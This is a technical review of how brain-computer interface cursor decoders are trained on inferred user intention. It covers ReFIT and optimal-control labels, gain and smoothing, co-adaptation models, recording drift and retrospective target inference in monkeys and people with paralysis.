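Gilja and colleagues tested ReFIT with two rhesus monkeys, each with 96 electrodes in motor and premotor cortex. They fitted a decoder to arm movements, let the monkey control the cursor with it, relabelled the data from that period, and fitted the final decoder to the relabelled data. They compared it with a velocity Kalman filter, a standard linear decoder that combines each new reading of neural activity with its previous estimate of the velocity. Each monkey moved the cursor between a central target and eight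 surrounding ones on four days, with each decoder and with its arm.

With ReFIT, the monkeys reached and held targets at least twice as fast as with the standard filter, and at 75–85% of the speed of their arm. In one representative sequence, 16 movements took 15.3 seconds with the arm, 16.9 with ReFIT and 32.2 with the standard filter. The largest difference was in stopping. The standard filter brought the cursor to the target only slightly later than ReFIT, but the cursor often overshot and needed several passes before it stayed there.

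Both the labels and a change to the decoder contributed to the doubling. Neurons in motor cortex respond partly to where the cursor is, and ReFIT subtracts the expected effect of position before it estimates velocity. The researchers found that labeling the holding periods with zero velocity helped even without a change to the decoder's structure.

Two other experiments help show how much the assumption of straight movements matters. In the first, monkey J steered around barriers successfully on 75% of trials with a ReFIT decoder, compared with 77% with its arm, even though the training labels had all pointed straight at targets. The labels had covered many directions, and the decoder received no information about the target during use, so the monkey could combine directions into a curved path. In the second, both monkeys watched a recorded cursor with their arms restrained during the first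 stage of training, and the final decoders worked about as well as those first trained on arm movements.

*Intention estimation in brain-machine interfaces* (2014) isolated the effect of the labels in ReFIT by building variants of the algorithm. Among decoders that went through both stages of training, relabeling increased the rate of target acquisition by 37% in one monkey and 59% in the other. It also strengthened the fitted relation between neural activity and velocity, and the relation changed less when the monkeys began to use the final decoder. The faster acquisition is better evidence for relabeling than the stronger fit, because the monkeys had to bring the cursor to real targets. The stronger fit is weak evidence by itself, since a decoder can fit wrong labels well.

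The same study found that a decoder trained in one stage did about as well as one trained in two, if the researchers relabeled the data. So in these monkeys the improvement came more from relabeling than from collecting data under brain control. Jarosiewicz and colleagues' two human participants benefited from closed-loop data, but that study compared kinds of data and did not try to isolate the effect of relabeling.

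*Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design* compared optimal-control labels with ReFIT-style labels. One monkey used each kind of decoder on 12 days, and only the labeling rule differed. With optimal-control labels, the monkey completed 26% more successful trials per minute and reached targets in 24% less time, with no significant change in accuracy. The researchers concluded that the new labels were probably closer to the monkey's strategy.

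### Gain and smoothing

Data from people led to a different conclusion. Willett and colleagues report that an earlier comparison of theirs had produced essentially identical decoders from the different labeling rules, apart from two settings. One is gain, which scales the speed of the cursor. The other is smoothing, which determines how much of the previous velocity carries over into the next time step. They write the cursor's velocity as

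vₜ₊₁ = α vₜ + (1 − α) β uₜ

where u is now the decoder's output before smoothing, β is the gain and α the smoothing. With steps of 20 milliseconds and α = 0.95, the cursor takes about 0.27 seconds to lose half of its old velocity. With α = 0.9 it takes about half as long.

The comparison used recordings from the BrainGate2 trial and covered ReFIT, optimal control, the piecewise-linear model and simpler rules such as position error. Decoded velocities differed by less than 5% in angular error and in how speed varied with distance from the target, but average gain and smoothing differed by more than 50%. The rules seemed to produce large differences in performance, but these virtually vanished once the researchers equalized gain and smoothing.

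The regression formula helps explain why the directions agree. Let m be the size of the label, f the strength of the user's push and e an arrow of length one that points at the target. The label is v* = m e, and the neural activity is n = f A e + noise. The first factor in the formula for the decoder becomes

Σ v* nᵀ = Σ m f e eᵀ Aᵀ + Σ m e noiseᵀ

If the noise is unrelated to the labels, the last sum is close to zero. If the targets lie evenly in all directions, and m and f depend only on distance, e eᵀ averages out to half of the identity matrix. For N time bins this leaves

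Σ v* nᵀ ≈ ½ N · average(m f) · Aᵀ

The labeling rule affects only one factor in the formula, average(m f), which is a single number, so every rule whose labels point at the target produces the same decoder up to a scale. For a user who always pushes equally hard, labels that average 6 cm per second would give a decoder 50% faster than labels that average 4. Real data fit these conditions only roughly. ReFIT in particular takes m from the decoded speed, which contains some of the noise.

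Labels also affect smoothing if the decoder is a Kalman filter. The filter needs a model of how velocity changes from one moment to the next, and researchers usually fit that model to the labels. If the labels change slowly, the filter gives more weight to its previous estimate, so it smooths more heavily.

The best gain and smoothing depend on the task. A fast cursor reaches a large target quickly but is hard to hold on a small one. In 134 blocks of trials with three participants, Willett and colleagues varied both settings while keeping the rest of the decoder fixed within each session. As the gain increased, the cursor touched the target sooner but took longer to settle there, so the total time was shortest at an intermediate gain. Their piecewise-linear model, fitted to as little as one block per session, accounted for more than 70% of the variation in each of four measures of performance.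 The effects of gain and smoothing are therefore large enough to make one labeling rule look better than another.

Standard calibration does not find the best decoder settings. Willett and colleagues simulated a user whose neural activity reflected the position error, and calibrated decoders with ReFIT labels. The resulting decoders were too fast for small targets, which the cursor circled, and too slow for large ones. Recalibrating several more times didn't help, because the gain kept falling and the smoothing kept rising. ReFIT copies its speeds from the previous decoder, so a slow decoder may produce slow labels and then an even slower decoder. This cannot be the whole explanation, because labels based on the position error also failed to find good settings. The two-monkey study of ReFIT variants also found that retraining on data from brain control made the cursor slower.

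Willett and colleagues then improved performance without new labels by changing only the decoded speed. They used their model to design a function that increased high speeds and kept low ones low. Participants T5 and T8 each used it in two sessions, alternating with a decoder whose gain and smoothing the researchers had already optimized with the model. Both participants reached targets sooner with the added function and could stop about as well.

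### Whether speed explains the disagreement

The 37% and 59% improvements in monkeys are consistent with the human comparison, because relabeling can matter a great deal even if the choice among rules that use the target matters little. The monkey improvements come from comparing relabeled data with data that kept the original labels, which often pointed in the wrong direction. The human comparison covered only rules that use the target, and almost all of those get the direction roughly right.

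The 26% improvement with optimal-control labels does conflict with it, and differences in gain and smoothing are the most likely explanation. The researchers kept the rest of the training procedure the same but did not equalize the gain and smoothing of the resulting decoders. They could also make the labels' speeds resemble the monkey's natural movements by changing the cost function's weight on effort, whereas ReFIT used the speeds the previous decoder had produced.

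The reported speeds partly support this explanation. If the monkey's paths were equally long with both decoders, reaching targets in 24% less time implies an average speed about 32% higher. Yet the maximum speed was only 6% higher, so a uniform increase in speed does not explain the result. Lighter smoothing could explain it, because the cursor would reach its full speed sooner. Smoothing in this decoder depends on how steeply the fitted firing rates change with velocity, and smaller labels make that relation steeper. The labeling rule could therefore have changed the smoothing as well as the gain. Maximum speed may also underestimate a change in gain, because the monkey may have pushed less hard when the cursor was fast, as the human participants did.

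Other explanations are possible. The monkey experiment used one animal, 15 to 20 recording channels and a decoder that updated with every spike, while the human comparison used a Kalman filter. Better labels might help one decoder more than another. Settling the question would require repeating the monkey experiment with equal gain and smoothing. Until then, the 26% is good evidence that the complete decoder worked better for this monkey, but weak evidence that its labels were closer to what the monkey intended.

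The human result also doesn't show that both labels describe the user correctly, even though the two decoders had nearly the same output. Willett and colleagues' participants braked according to the cursor's speed. The simpler label, based on position error, does not represent that speed, but it produced an equally good decoder. This is a reason to choose the simplest rule and tune the speed separately if the goal is only a working cursor, but working out what the user was trying to do at a particular moment still requires choosing between the models.

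### Position error in recent work

Position error is still used for that second purpose. In *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026) studied four people with spinal cord injuries and defined "motor intent" as the vector from the cursor to the target. They justify this definition by the finding that other definitions give the same decoding accuracy. They used the label to analyze how well neural activity reflected intent, and did not train the movement decoder on it.

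For calibration, they changed the cursor's behavior instead of the labels. After a first stage in which participants watched an automatic cursor, the software suppressed any movement perpendicular to the line between cursor and target. In the earlier example, only the part of (6, 0) along this line would remain, which is (2.16, 2.88). This velocity has the same direction as those produced by the three relabeling rules, but its speed is 3.6 cm per second. If the recorded velocity is then used as the label, the assumption of a straight path is already in the data before any relabeling.

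The researchers also trained a classifier to recognize errors from neural activity, so that the software could cut the cursor's speed to 30% of its decoded value when the classifier detected an error. They labeled a moment as an error if the cursor was getting farther from the target. By that definition the example movement is correct even though it is 53 degrees off course, because going right at 6 cm per second brings the cursor closer to the target at 3.6 cm per second. Gontier and colleagues point out that a cursor could spiral slowly inward and never count as an error. They checked that the angle between the cursor's path and the target was larger, on average, during the periods the classifier flagged.

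In three of the four participants, neural activity differed significantly between correct movements and the 200 milliseconds before an error began. The participants may have seen that the cursor was about to go wrong, or a spontaneous change in activity may have caused the error. Position error labels these moments like any others, with an arrow pointing at the target. That label is right if the participant kept aiming at the target and only the recorded activity changed, but wrong if the participant's aim changed too.

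## What a wrong assumption does to the decoder

To find out how much control suffers when a decoder is trained on wrong labels, Merel and colleagues ran a simulation in which they chose the user's intention, generated neural activity from it, and trained the decoder on labels they knew to be wrong.

### Imitating an oracle

They call the source of the labels an "intention-oracle". It is a rule that takes the positions of the cursor and the target and returns the velocity that the user is supposed to want. ReFIT's rotated velocities are one example. Their training loop adapts an existing imitation-learning algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

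1. The user tries to reach a target while the current decoder moves the cursor.
2. At every time step, the software queries the oracle and stores its velocity with the neural activity.
3. After the reach, the software adds these pairs to the data from all earlier reaches.
4. It refits the decoder to the whole collection, and the next reach begins.

A poor decoder takes the cursor to places where a good one would not, so this loop collects labels for the situations the decoders actually produce. In early reaches, the software can help the user by mixing the oracle's velocity into the cursor's movement.

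Without access to the target, no decoder can copy the oracle perfectly. Merel and colleagues therefore compare the training with the best fixed decoder of the same kind. If o is the oracle's velocity, and smoothing is left out, the loss of a decoder D on reach k is

ℓₖ(D) = Σₜ ‖D nₜ − oₜ‖²

and the regret after K reaches is

Regret = Σₖ ℓₖ(Dₖ) − min_D Σₖ ℓₖ(D)

where Dₖ is the decoder in use on reach k. They prove that the expected total loss is at most the sum of the best decoder's loss, a term for the assisted reaches, and the regret. For a linear decoder refitted to all the data, the regret grows no faster than the logarithm of K, so the average excess per reach shrinks toward zero. The bound on that average is five times smaller after 100 reaches than after 10.

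These formulas don't include the user's true intention. A small regret means the decoder's output is about as close to the oracle's velocity as this kind of decoder can get. If the oracle is wrong, the loop still converges, but the decoder learns to approximate the wrong velocity well.

### Noise, rotation and curved paths

The simulated users moved a cursor in three dimensions with ten neurons, each with about as much noise as signal. With a correct oracle, control stopped improving after fewer than ten reaches. Merel and colleagues then altered the user's intention before generating the neural activity but left the labels unchanged.

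One alteration added a random vector to each intended velocity, equal to it in size at a noise level of 100%. Control got worse gradually as the noise increased, both for the cursor and for a simulated monkey arm with 26 joint angles. A two-dimensional calculation that ignores noise in the neurons shows why the damage is limited. At the 100% level, only half of the variation in the user's intention is related to the label, so the regression makes the decoder half as responsive. The cursor then moves at half the labeled velocity plus half the random vector. The random parts mostly cancel out over a movement, so the cursor still heads for the target, but slowly and unsteadily.

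A constant error has a different effect. Suppose that the user always intends to move 30 degrees to the left of the target, at half the speed in the label. If v* is the velocity the user really intends, then

v* = M o, with M = 0.5 R

where R is a counterclockwise turn of 30 degrees. When the label is (6, 0), the user intends (2.6, 1.5), which has a speed of 3. The neural activity is

n = A v* + noise = A M o + noise

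The regression looks for a decoder that turns n back into o. If the noise is small, it finds one with D A M ≈ I, where I is the identity matrix, so

D A ≈ M⁻¹ = 2 R⁻¹

This decoder rotates every intended velocity 30 degrees clockwise and doubles its magnitude. The user's intended velocity of (2.6, 1.5) becomes (6, 0), and the cursor goes straight to the target at the labeled speed. The wrong assumption is now part of the decoder, and neither the loss nor the user's performance shows it.

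The recordings don't show it either, because the regression depends on A and M only through their product. A second user could produce the same product by intending exactly what the labels say, if their neurons had preferred directions 30 degrees further clockwise and half the modulation. No analysis of the neural activity and the labels can distinguish these two users.

The halved speed may still make control worse. If a weaker intention produces weaker neural activity while the noise stays the same, a decoder that doubles the signal also doubles the noise. Merel and colleagues therefore expect a change in gain to affect control only if it changes the signal-to-noise ratio. The rotated aim doesn't have this problem as long as the user maintains it. If the user later aims straight at targets with full effort, the cursor will set off 30 degrees to the right and twice as fast as intended.

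Merel and colleagues consider a constant rotation unrealistic. If the label points straight at the target and the user's intention is always 30 degrees off, a cursor that did what the user intended would not go straight to the target, and someone who completes the task efficiently presumably doesn't intend that. This argument is stronger against large rotations than small ones. A cursor that always moves at 30 degrees to the target's direction spirals inward along a path 1/cos 30°, or about 1.15, times as long as a straight line. At 60 degrees, the path would be twice as long as a straight line. The argument also assumes that users know how the cursor will respond to them.

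They therefore simulated users who do reach the target efficiently, but along a curve. Far from the target, the user aims up to 45 degrees to one side of it, and this offset shrinks to zero as the cursor gets close. A simple decoder cannot undo the offset because it has no information about how far away the target is. It learns a compromise that corrects too little at the start of a movement and too much near the end.

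The compromise impairs control less than one might expect. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the offset is 45 degrees in half of the time bins and zero in the other half. The regression then gives a correction of 22.5 degrees, so the cursor is always 22.5 degrees off, to one side or the other, and its path is only about 8% longer than a straight line. In the simulations, control declined gradually as the offset grew. At 45 degrees it was noticeably worse, but the simulated users could still do the task.

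So a working cursor is weak evidence that the labels match what the user intends. The simulated users also never try to work out how the cursor responds to them, which is an important omission.

### A mistaken idea of the cursor

A real user may aim sensibly but be wrong about how their neural activity moves the cursor. *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (2015) studied this in two monkeys with restrained arms. The monkeys moved a cursor from the center of a screen to one of 16 targets, using an average of 26 recorded units (single neurons or small groups) in one monkey and 39 in the other. They succeeded on nearly every trial, taking less than a second on average, but some paths were roundabout.

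The researchers knew exactly what each unit did to the cursor, because they had set the mapping themselves:

v = B u

where u is the list of spike counts. They then looked for a second set of weights, B̃, to describe what the monkey seemed to expect each unit to do:

ṽ = B̃ u

One monkey saw the cursor's movements 100 milliseconds late, and the other saw them 133 milliseconds late. For each 33-millisecond step, the method starts from the last cursor position the monkey could have seen. It then applies the candidate weights to the neural activity since that point to calculate the position and velocity the monkey would expect now. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that make the expected velocity point as directly as possible from the expected position to the target, without constraining the speed.

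The researchers tested the fitted weights on trials they had left out of the fitting, measuring error as the angle by which the cursor would have missed the target. The error was 70% smaller with the internal model than with the real mapping in one monkey and 59% smaller in the other, or about 65% overall. Even on trials where the cursor took a roundabout path, the internal model would mostly have sent it straight to the target, given the same neural activity.

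A single fixed internal model can be right for some movements and wrong for others. Suppose one unit pushes a cursor right and another pushes it up, but a monkey expects the second unit to push up and to the left. The monkey will move the cursor right without trouble, because that takes only the first unit. When it tries to move up and to the left, however, the cursor will go straight up. A constant rotation would instead affect every direction equally.

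The researchers checked several other explanations for the errors. The monkeys could move the cursor in almost every direction with the real mapping, so they were able to produce the right neural patterns. Simulated monkeys with a correct internal model and realistic noise had smaller errors under the real mapping, the opposite of the real monkeys' result. When the researchers shuffled the neural activity without changing the cursor's movements, the internal model no longer explained the errors, so the explanation depends on information in the neural activity that the cursor's path does not contain.

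This is good evidence that the real mapping was a poor guide to where the monkeys were aiming, but weaker evidence that the monkeys held a mistaken belief. The researchers calibrated the real mapping on only 40 to 50 trials, by regressing spike rates on target directions. The internal model comes from a similar fit to more data, so it may partly be a better estimate of how the neurons relate to aim. The method also assumes that the monkeys aim straight at the target, so its success cannot fully confirm that assumption.

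The speeds are a more independent check, because the fitting made no assumption about them. Judging by the internal model, the monkeys were trying to hold the cursor more still before a movement, and move it faster during the movement, than the real mapping allowed. This fits the demands of the task and may help explain why stopping a cursor is so difficult.

The study supports training decoders on labels that point at the target. When the cursor takes a roundabout path, such a label describes the monkey's aim better than the cursor's recorded velocity does. But the real mapping was also derived from target directions, and it still did not match the monkey's internal model, so labels with roughly the right direction do not guarantee a decoder that matches the user. The researchers suggest that using the internal model as the decoder might improve control, but they did not test this.

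The labels also need a starting point. An earlier study of one monkey, *Internal Models Engaged by Brain-computer Interface Control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2012), found that the animal's commands fitted the cursor's current position better than the position the animal had last seen, about 130 milliseconds earlier. The study concludes that labels should start from the current position.

### When the user adapts

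Users can also change their neural activity to suit the decoder. In 20 further experiments, Golub and colleagues let the monkey practice with one decoder for about 160 trials, then rotated the decoder's preferred directions for half the units by 60 degrees. If all units contribute equally, this turns the cursor's movements by about 30 degrees. On the first trial shown after one such change, the neural activity would still have sent the cursor to the target under the old decoder, but at one moment the new decoder's direction was off by 51 degrees. The neural activity suited the old decoder better for the first 48 trials and the new one better from about the 80th, and it was still changing after 240 trials.

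Adaptation like this can make a wrong decoder look right. Suppose that bad labels have produced a decoder that turns every intended velocity 30 degrees clockwise:

D₀ A = R⁻¹

At first the cursor veers to the right of each target. The user learns to aim 30 degrees to the left, so v* = R o, and the cursor goes straight. If the researchers now retrain with labels that point at the target, the neural activity is n = A R o and the regression gives

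D A R = I, so D A = R⁻¹ = D₀ A

The new decoder does the same as the old one. Merel and colleagues considered this constant rotation implausible, but here the user's aim is efficient because the decoder has the opposite error. This could not happen in their simulations, which held the user's neural code fixed.

After enough practice, though, the user may no longer aim to the left at all. The activity that used to go with "30 degrees left" might now be how this user intends "straight ahead". Both descriptions fit the equations, for the same reason that the equations could not separate A from M. Users could report that they are deliberately aiming to one side, but they may have nothing to report once the learning has become automatic.

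In 2013, Merel, Fox and colleagues modeled a user and a decoder that both adapt in *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*. Madduri (2024) tested such a model with 14 people who had no known motor disorder in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*. The participants used the muscles of one forearm to make a cursor follow a moving target. The signals came from 64 electrodes on the skin, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about brain recordings. The label was again the vector from the cursor to the target, scaled to a velocity. Each five-minute trial began with random decoder weights, and about every 20 seconds the software averaged the current decoder with one fitted to the latest data.

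Participants' tracking improved during the trials. In all 14 participants, the muscle activity for a given direction also changed between the first and last 30 seconds, which suggests they were adapting along with the decoder. When each update replaced 75% of the decoder instead of 25%, tracking improved less and the estimated user behavior changed less. Madduri suggests the decoder may have been changing too fast for people to follow. Drawing on earlier work with scalp electrodes, *Fine-Tuning Strategies for Continual Online EEG Motor Imagery Decoding* (2025) similarly notes that some stability in the decoder tends to help users learn.

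Madduri describes the user and the decoder as two players in a game. Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, stresses that this game is cooperative, since both players want the cursor on the target. In a one-dimensional version, E is how strongly the user responds to the task, D is the decoder's gain, and control is perfect when D E = 1. Each player also pays a penalty for effort:

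user's cost = (1 − D E)² + λ_E E²
decoder's cost = (1 − D E)² + λ_D D²

Setting each player's derivative to zero gives, besides the solution in which both do nothing,

D E = 1 − √(λ_E λ_D) and E² / D² = λ_D / λ_E

If both penalties are 0.01, D E is 0.99 and the user and the decoder put in equal effort. If the researchers raise the decoder's penalty to 0.04, D E falls only to 0.98, but the user works 41% harder. The cursor behaves almost the same, so its performance gives little sign of the extra effort.

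In the experiment, too, a tenfold increase in the decoder's penalty lowered the decoder's gain and raised users' estimated effort, but did not significantly change how much their tracking improved. When the lower penalty led to a higher gain, some users relaxed and kept the cursor's speed about the same, others worked as hard as before and let it move faster, and the rest did some of both. A decoder's gain can therefore be wrong for a particular user without the tracking error showing it.

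The equations also have a solution in which D and E are both negative, so a user and a decoder could in theory settle on a backward code that still works. In practice, the random starting weights had no significant effect on performance and only a slight effect on where the user and the decoder ended up. Madduri suggests that people may prefer some ways of controlling the cursor from the start. If so, a user is less likely to end up with an arbitrary code than the equations imply.

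Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, questions how much such experiments reveal about the user. Madduri estimated the user's behavior by regressing muscle activity on the state of the task, such as the distance to the target. But the decoder affects which distances occur. Suppose a user always pushes toward the target with a strength of 1. While the decoder is poor and the cursor is typically 10 cm away, the regression gives a strength of 0.1 per centimeter. Once the decoder improves and the typical distance falls to 2 cm, it gives 0.5, a fivefold increase in apparent responsiveness even though the user's behavior hasn't changed.

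Different users can also produce the same estimate. Someone who pushes with a strength of 0.5 per centimeter throughout will look the same as someone who alternates between 0.25 and 0.75 at the same distances. Waggoner proves a general version of this result and proposes adding small random changes to the decoder to separate the user's response from the situations the decoder creates. Madduri's main comparison is still valid, because she varied the decoder's settings in random order and the joint behavior changed with them, but it is less certain how much of that change took place in the user.

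In speech decoders, better performance may come from the user's neural control, updates to the decoder or stronger assumptions about likely words, and it is hard to tell which, according to *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of the field. In *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Nagarajan (2026) warns that a system that keeps adapting to signs of success, such as how quickly a user accepts its suggestions, may drift away from what the user means. She gives no data showing that this happens. She proposes testing for it by feeding the same decoded neural activity through different kinds of assistance and asking users whether the result is what they meant.

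### Lapses of attention and changes of mind

If a user stops paying attention or decides to go somewhere else, only some of the labels are wrong. Suppose the user aims at something other than the target in 10% of the time bins. If these other aims are spread evenly in all directions, they cancel out in the regression, and the cursor is about 10% slower but unbiased. If they are always a quarter turn to the left of the target, the decoder also learns to turn the user's intentions about 6 degrees to the right. A habit, such as glancing back at the center of the screen and drifting toward it, could therefore do more harm than occasional daydreaming.

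The damage also depends on how the software updates the decoder. A rule that refits to all the data keeps a bad reach permanently, but the reach's share of the data shrinks from 10% after 10 reaches to 1% after 100. An averaging rule like Madduri's reduces the weight of older data with each update. When each update replaces 25% of the decoder, a bad batch starts with a weight of 25% and drops below 5% after six more updates, or about two minutes. When each update replaces 75%, the bad batch starts with a weight of 75% but drops below 5% after only two more updates.

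Merel and colleagues favor keeping all the data on theoretical grounds, because the averaging rule's regret may grow in proportion to the number of reaches. They add that averaging may still be useful when a distracted user has produced meaningless data or when the neural code changes. Software cannot easily choose between the rules by itself, because a lapse in attention and a change in the neural code both appear as neural activity that no longer fits the labels.

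Discarding trials that look like lapses is risky too. In the 2015 study, neural activity on trials with roundabout paths usually pointed at the target according to the internal model, even though such paths might suggest that the monkey had lost interest. Discarding those trials would have removed the examples that best showed where the decoder was wrong.

For an oracle that is often wrong, Merel and colleagues suggest combining its labels with a reward signal for each target the user reaches. This could help when the user takes an unexpected route, but it would not help when the user changes their mind, because the software would still reward the decoder for reaching a target the user no longer wanted.

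## Inferring targets and words during everyday use

Even a decoder trained on correct labels gets worse over time, because the relation between neural activity and intention changes. This change, called drift, happens because the electrode arrays move slightly and wear out, and because individual neurons change how they respond. Refitting the decoder requires new labels, but when someone is writing an email or browsing the web, researchers have no cue to show which key or link the person wants. They can interrupt the user for another calibration or infer the target from what the user does.

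Interruptions for calibration are still common. T15, the participant in Card and colleagues' study, calibrated his cursor each day with instructed targets. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that participant T18 reached 110 characters per minute by attempting the finger movements of typing, and that his decoder also needed daily recalibration to compensate for drift.

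### Drift in one participant over five years

Wilson and colleagues measured two kinds of drift in T5's 73 sessions. In the first, a neuron's baseline changes, and the decoder turns the extra or missing spikes into a bias, a constant cursor velocity that the user didn't intend. The researchers divided the size of this bias by the strength of the decoder's output toward the target when the cursor was far away and T5 was pushing hardest. Within a session, this ratio averaged 0.24 on new data. After one to two weeks its median was 0.79, which makes control almost impossible. At 0.79, full effort would move the cursor at 21% of its normal top speed against the bias and 179% along with it.

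Software can remove much of the bias without knowing what the user wants, because it needs only each channel's average firing rate. In one pair of sessions, updating the averages raised R², the share of the variation in the labels that the decoder explains, from −0.21 to 0.23. (A negative value is worse than always guessing the average.)

In the second kind of drift, the preferred directions or the depth of modulation change. Updating the averages doesn't repair this, so the decoder has to be refitted with new labels. In another pair of sessions, R² was still −0.016 after the update, while a newly fitted decoder reached 0.53.

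Wilson and colleagues measured the second kind by fitting a decoder to each session and calculating the angle between two decoders' weights. At 0 degrees the decoders are the same up to a scale, and at 90 degrees they have nothing in common. The median angle was 41 degrees within a session and 71 degrees for sessions one to two weeks apart, while the median R² fell from 0.39 to 0.21. The 41 degrees probably come mostly from imprecise fits, so the 71 degrees overstate the drift. The cursor would veer by 71 degrees if every preferred direction turned together, but if each channel changes in its own way, the old decoder's output mainly gets weaker and noisier.

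T5's recordings may be unusually unstable, and Wilson and colleagues mention a study in which fixed decoders worked on monkey recordings for hundreds of days. But in *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues also report that people's cursor control degrades as the relation between intention and neural activity shifts. In *Virtual typing by people with tetraplegia using a self-calibrating intracortical brain-computer interface*, Jarosiewicz, Sarma and colleagues (2015) suggest why people may have more trouble than monkeys. The human brain moves more inside the skull, the electrode wires are 13 cm long instead of 3 cm and pick up more noise, and participants use the system at home rather than in a shielded laboratory.

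### Working backward from a selection

The 2015 study introduced retrospective target inference (RTI). When the user selects a key, the software assumes they had been heading for it and labels the earlier movement with arrows from the cursor to that key. Ordinary calibration also uses labels that point at the target, but in RTI the user has chosen the target.

The software has no record of when the user started moving toward the key, so Jarosiewicz and colleagues used three rules to pick the time bins. They kept only the last five seconds before a selection, kept only bins in which the cursor was getting closer to the key, and dropped bins too close to the selection in distance or time. The last rule also limits how much typing errors distort the labels. If the user hits a key 2 cm to the side of the one they wanted, the label is off by 11 degrees when the cursor is 10 cm away, but by 45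 degrees when it is 2 cm away. The second rule has the same drawback as discarding roundabout trials, because it removes moments when the old decoder was plainly wrong.

Four people with paralysis typed first with a standard decoder and then with one calibrated by RTI from the typing itself. Over 19 sessions they averaged 11.4 correct characters per minute with the standard decoder and 12.0 with RTI, a difference well within the noise. Practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison because the standard decoder always came first, but a large loss of control would have been obvious.

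RTI was one of three corrections in that system. The second updated the average firing rates between periods of typing. Updating them during typing was unsafe because a user who pushes against a bias changes their own average activity, and the software would have absorbed that effort into the baseline. The third correction, used during typing, kept a running average of the fast cursor movements and subtracted it from the velocity. This also relies on an assumption about intention, that the user's fast movements go about equally in all directions.

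With all three corrections on, two participants typed for one to two hours or more, in five sessions, without slowing down. With all three off, both slowed significantly. Participant T7 became unable to type, but correcting just the averages and the bias later in the session restored his ability. He then made 11.1 correct selections per minute with an RTI decoder and 13.5 with the standard decoder from the start of the session. Over an hour or two, then, the decline came mainly from changes in baseline, which can be corrected without labels.

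Changes in preferred direction matter more over weeks. Participant T6 typed in six sessions over 42 days with no instructed targets after the first day, and stayed at least about as fast as she had been at the start. The researchers didn't run a similar series without RTI, so it is uncertain how much of that stability came from the labels. The series ended when click detection became unreliable. In *Retrospectively supervised click decoder calibration for self-calibrating point-and-click brain–computer interfaces*, Jarosiewicz, Sarma and colleagues (2016) then also recalibrated the click decoder from everyday use, and participant T9 typed freely over 29 days. They labeled a time bin "click" if the existing decoder had detected a click in it. Unlike a label based on a selected key, this one comes only from the decoder, so a false click is used as a training example of a real one.

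RTI also needs the user to reach some targets. Jarosiewicz and colleagues simulated 80 neurons and changed the preferred directions of some at random. When they changed a quarter or half of the neurons, RTI restored control in all 20 runs, within one or two three-minute blocks. With three quarters changed, it succeeded in 17 of 20. With all of them changed, it usually failed, but in two runs the cursor happened to reach four targets in the first block. The labels from those targets improved the decoder enough to reach more targets in the next block, and by the fourth block control was perfect.

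### A model with a hidden target

RTI learns only from movements that end in a selection, and it treats every label as equally certain. Wilson and colleagues' method, probabilistic retrospective inference of targets (PRI-T), uses the cursor's whole path and estimates how certain each label is. PRI-T is a hidden Markov model, in which an unobservable state (here the user's target) changes from step to step with fixed probabilities and affects something observable (here the cursor's movement).

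The model divides the screen into a 20 by 20 grid of squares, and the target is always in one of these 400 squares. At first, all squares are equally probable. In each 20-millisecond step, the target stays where it is with a probability of 0.999 and otherwise jumps to one of the other 399 squares, all equally likely.

The observation model describes how the cursor moves if the target is at a certain place. Let θ be the angle between the cursor's velocity and the direction from the cursor to that place. Then

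P(θ) ∝ exp(κ cos θ)

so the cursor usually moves roughly toward the target. The number κ sets how closely. If κ is 0, all directions are equally likely. Close to a target, a small change in the cursor's position changes the angle a great deal, so κ depends on the distance d:

κ = κ₀ / (1 + exp(−β(d − d₀)))

κ is nearly κ₀ far from the target and half of κ₀ at a distance of d₀. The researchers chose these constants by searching for the values that gave the best decoders.

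The software then looks for the most likely sequence of targets. For every place h and step t, it computes the score of the best sequence that ends there:

Sₜ(h) = P(θₜ | h) · max over h′ of [P(h | h′) Sₜ₋₁(h′)]

After the last step it picks the place with the highest score and traces the sequence back to the beginning. Because of the transition rule, this sequence changes targets only if the readings after the change favor the new target by about 400,000 to 1. If κ is 2 and the new target is 60 degrees away from the old one, each reading that points straight at the new target favors it by 2.7 to 1, so 13 such readings, or about a quarter of a second, are enough.

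A related calculation gives the probability of every place at every step, given the whole recording. The weight wₜ is the square of the highest of these probabilities. With the inferred target ĥ and the cursor position p, the new decoder is the one that minimizes

Σₜ wₜ ‖(ĥₜ − pₜ) − D nₜ‖²

This is the same regression used in calibration, with position error as the label, except that the target is a pseudo-label and uncertain moments get less weight.

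### A confident mistake

An example with two targets shows what can go wrong. From the cursor, one target lies at 0 degrees and the other at 60 degrees, and the user wants the first. The decoder produces movements at 10, 20 and 5 degrees. κ is 2, both targets are equally probable beforehand, and the cursor is far enough away that the targets' directions stay about the same.

| Decoded direction | Error if the target is at 0° | Error if the target is at 60° |
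|---|---|---|
| 10° | 10° | 50° |
| 20° | 20° | 40° |
| 5° | 5° | 55° |
| Sum of the cosines | 2.92 | 1.98 |

The odds in favor of the first target are exp(2 × (2.92 − 1.98)), or about 6.5 to 1, which is a probability of 87%.

Now suppose that drift has turned every decoded direction by 60 degrees, so the same intention produces readings of 70, 80 and 65 degrees. The sums are 0.94 for the first target and 2.92 for the second, which gives odds of 53 to 1 for the wrong target, or a probability of 98%. The weights are the squares of these probabilities, so the wrong label gets a weight of 0.96, while the correct label got only 0.75 without drift. The weights measure how well the readings fit a target under a model that doesn't allow for the decoder having turned. In T5's recordings, weighting the labels by confidence gave better decoders than treating them equally, but with another participant,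 T11, it gave worse ones.

If the user is controlling the cursor, the mistake usually doesn't last. Suppose both targets are 10 cm away and the cursor sets off straight toward the wrong one. The user sees this and keeps aiming at the right one from wherever the cursor is, so the path bends. When the cursor is 5 cm from the right target, it is still moving 60 degrees off that target but 137 degrees off the wrong one, so a single reading favors the right target by about 12 to 1. Readings favor the right target, to varying degrees, over most of the path, so most of the labels are correct and the next decoder will turn the cursor less.

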